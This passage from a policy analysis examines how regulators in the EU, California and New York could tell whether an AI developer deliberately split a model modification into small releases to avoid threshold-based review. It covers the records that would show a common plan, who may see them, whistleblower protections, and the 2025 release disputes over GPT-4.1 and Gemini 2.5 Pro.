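The planned version would give the European Commission a strong argument for treating the updates as one modification. The Commission might not have to wait until M4, where the running total passes the threshold. A company that modifies a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will reach the threshold. If the five updates are one modification, the company knew it would reach the threshold when its board approved the computation, before it had released anything.

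In the complaints version, the company could reasonably say it had made five small changes. The Commission would have to rely on its underlying test of significant change, and a rise from 50 to 66 would be good evidence that the change was significant.

### Records that would distinguish the two versions

A reviewer who saw only the released models couldn't tell which version was true. These internal records would help.

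| Record | What it might contain in the planned version | What it might contain in the complaints version |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation history | Five updates in a line, with some data prepared for later models | Five updates in a line, with data chosen to fix each complaint |
| Compute accounts | One allocation of 4×10^25 FLOP before M0's release | Five allocations of 8×10^24 FLOP, each after a complaint |
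| Development plans | Target abilities and dates for M5 in month 0 | No mention of M4 until shortly before work on it began |
| Results from unreleased checkpoints | Early tests of abilities intended for later releases | Tests of one fix at a time |
| Reasons for release timing | A schedule that the board fixed in advance | Dates that depended on the complaint and the time needed to fix it |

The derivation history is most useful for identifying which models belong in the series. If the developer sold M3 under a new name, the history would show that M3 came from M2. The history can't establish a common plan, because the line of descent is the same in both versions.

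Compute records are harder to explain away, because developers have to reserve chips well in advance. The European Commission expects a provider to estimate a model's cumulative training compute before the large pre-training run and to document its assumptions. The estimate would be 1.2×10^26 FLOP in the planned version, if it included the updates, and 8×10^25 FLOP in the complaints version. A provider that estimated 1.2×10^26 FLOP in month 0 would find it difficult to claim later that nobody had thought beyond M0. However, a provider might leave out planned updates, since the Commission's guidelines aren't explicit about work done after release.

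Results from unreleased checkpoints could be the most revealing. Suppose the developer already had a checkpoint scoring 70 in month 1, but released weaker versions scoring 54, 58, 62 and 66 before releasing the finished model as M5. Those releases would be stages in the launch of one model. This still wouldn't prove that the developer wanted to avoid review, because it might have held the stronger version back while it built safeguards. The reasons it gave at the time would matter a great deal.

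Ordinary business records can also mislead. A developer might reserve computing capacity without knowing what it will train, or change its plans several times. A reviewer should therefore check whether several records agree rather than rely on one.

### Who can see these records

The EU gives its regulator the most access. Signatories to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* must give the AI Office their Model Reports without redactions, except those required by national security law. The AI Office would therefore see the six-month plans in M0's report, which should cover M1 to M3. The provider must also estimate in its safety framework when it will have a model above the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. If M0's developer had forecast such a model for month 8, it couldn't easily present M4 as a surprise.

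The Code also requires signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and to show these records to the AI Office on request. Signatories don't have to keep the records in one place. A purely commercial decision about a release date may fall outside this duty, even though it could be the best evidence of why a developer chose five releases.

The European Commission warns that it may request more detailed information from providers that don't sign the Code, including about modifications throughout a model's life. It can also demand an evaluation, order a provider to reduce the risks or recall the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that build products on a model can file a reasoned complaint, which may help when they notice that the model's behaviour has changed more than the developer admits.

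California's officials would see much less. *SB 53* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists no disclosure duty that requires a developer to hand over its compute accounts or development plans. A developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, but must keep the full text for five years. The attorney general could seek further records in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to bring one.

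New York has broader authority to request information from developers. Under the New York State Senate's text, a large developer must file a disclosure statement containing "all the information required by the office". It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes or ownership of the model is transferred. The items listed in the Act concern owners and contact details, but the office could try to require a list of updates as well. A developer also needs the office's agreement to provide summaries of internal risk on a schedule other than every three months, whereas a developer in California can set its own schedule.

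Auditors have limited access. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces an earlier draft that would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The auditors would have checked whether a developer followed its own safety protocol, so they might have found a broken promise to add up changes but not a split that the protocol allowed. In the EU, outside evaluators should receive past test results where relevant. They could then compare M3's score with M0's, but this wouldn't show why the developer chose the release dates.

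#### Whistleblowers

An employee may be the only person willing to show a regulator the memo that proves deliberate splitting. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of contractors among the amendments. The think tank Future of Privacy Forum (2025) says in *California's SB 53* that the law protects contractors too, but the committee's list is better evidence of what the legislature did. A contractor who prepared training data for all five updates would therefore have no protection under SB 53.

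An engineer outside the risk team might still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report a violation of the law. But splitting a project may not violate anything, since a developer whose framework promises only to compare each release with the previous one may be complying with that framework. The engineer's case would be stronger if the developer had promised to count changes cumulatively or had made misleading statements about the risk.

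The EU's Code is broader in one respect. Samwald and colleagues count it as a sign of a healthy risk culture when a company doesn't retaliate against "any person" who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they acquired through work for the company, which could include contractors. However, this is one of several examples of good practice, not a separate right that a contractor could enforce, and the person must have reasonable grounds to believe the information.

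### GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Two disputes from spring 2025 show how hard it is to judge a developer's reasons from outside. In both, a company released a model without the safety report that many people expected.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 wouldn't have a separate card because it was not a frontier model. When the model reached ChatGPT in May, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, added that it introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was no more intelligent than o3, for which OpenAI had published a system card.

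This explanation depends on which model GPT-4.1 is compared with. GPT-4.1 may not have exceeded o3, but it scored 21.4 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, according to OpenAI's own launch figures. That was a large improvement among the less expensive GPT-4 models. OpenAI's reasoning is fair about maximum capability, since a person who wanted dangerous help could already use o3. It is less convincing about behaviour and safeguards, which may differ between two models whatever their test scores.

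The public evidence doesn't point to splitting. OpenAI made one substantial release, which it decided didn't need a report, rather than dividing the improvement into steps that each fell below a limit. Outsiders can't rule out a larger plan because OpenAI hasn't published the model's compute accounts or full derivation, but that isn't evidence of such a plan.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model on 25 March 2025 and soon offered it free to users of its Gemini app. Tulsee Doshi, who led the product, told TechCrunch that Google wanted feedback from a limited release and would publish a model card when the model became generally available. She said the company had already done safety testing. Google published a model card in mid-April, and critics said it had too little detail. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its international safety commitments.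 Google told *Time* it was meeting them.

Gemini 2.5 Pro went through further preview versions before its general release on 17 June. These would count as one project under each of the planning, time and end-result tests, since Google had announced from the start that a general release would follow and it came within three months. But a staged launch isn't deliberate splitting. Google was open about the connection between the versions, and nothing public suggests that it divided them to stay below a threshold. The stronger criticism is that Google postponed the report by labelling the model "experimental" while the public was already using it.

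Neither company had a legal duty to publish at the time, because the EU's rules for general-purpose models didn't apply until August 2025 and SB 53 didn't take effect until January 2026. The same explanations would be less convincing now. The European Commission considers a model to be on the market once people in the EU can use it through an app, a website or a programming interface, whatever the company calls the release. A signatory to the Code can delay its full Model Report by up to 15 business days, but only if it supplies an interim report and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

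American law leaves more room for dispute. Whether GPT-4.1 was a frontier model would depend on its training compute, not on how it compared with o3. A developer in Google's position might cite New York's exception for giving a model to others mainly to develop or evaluate it. That argument would be plausible for a trial with a few hundred testers but hard to defend for a free app open to the public.
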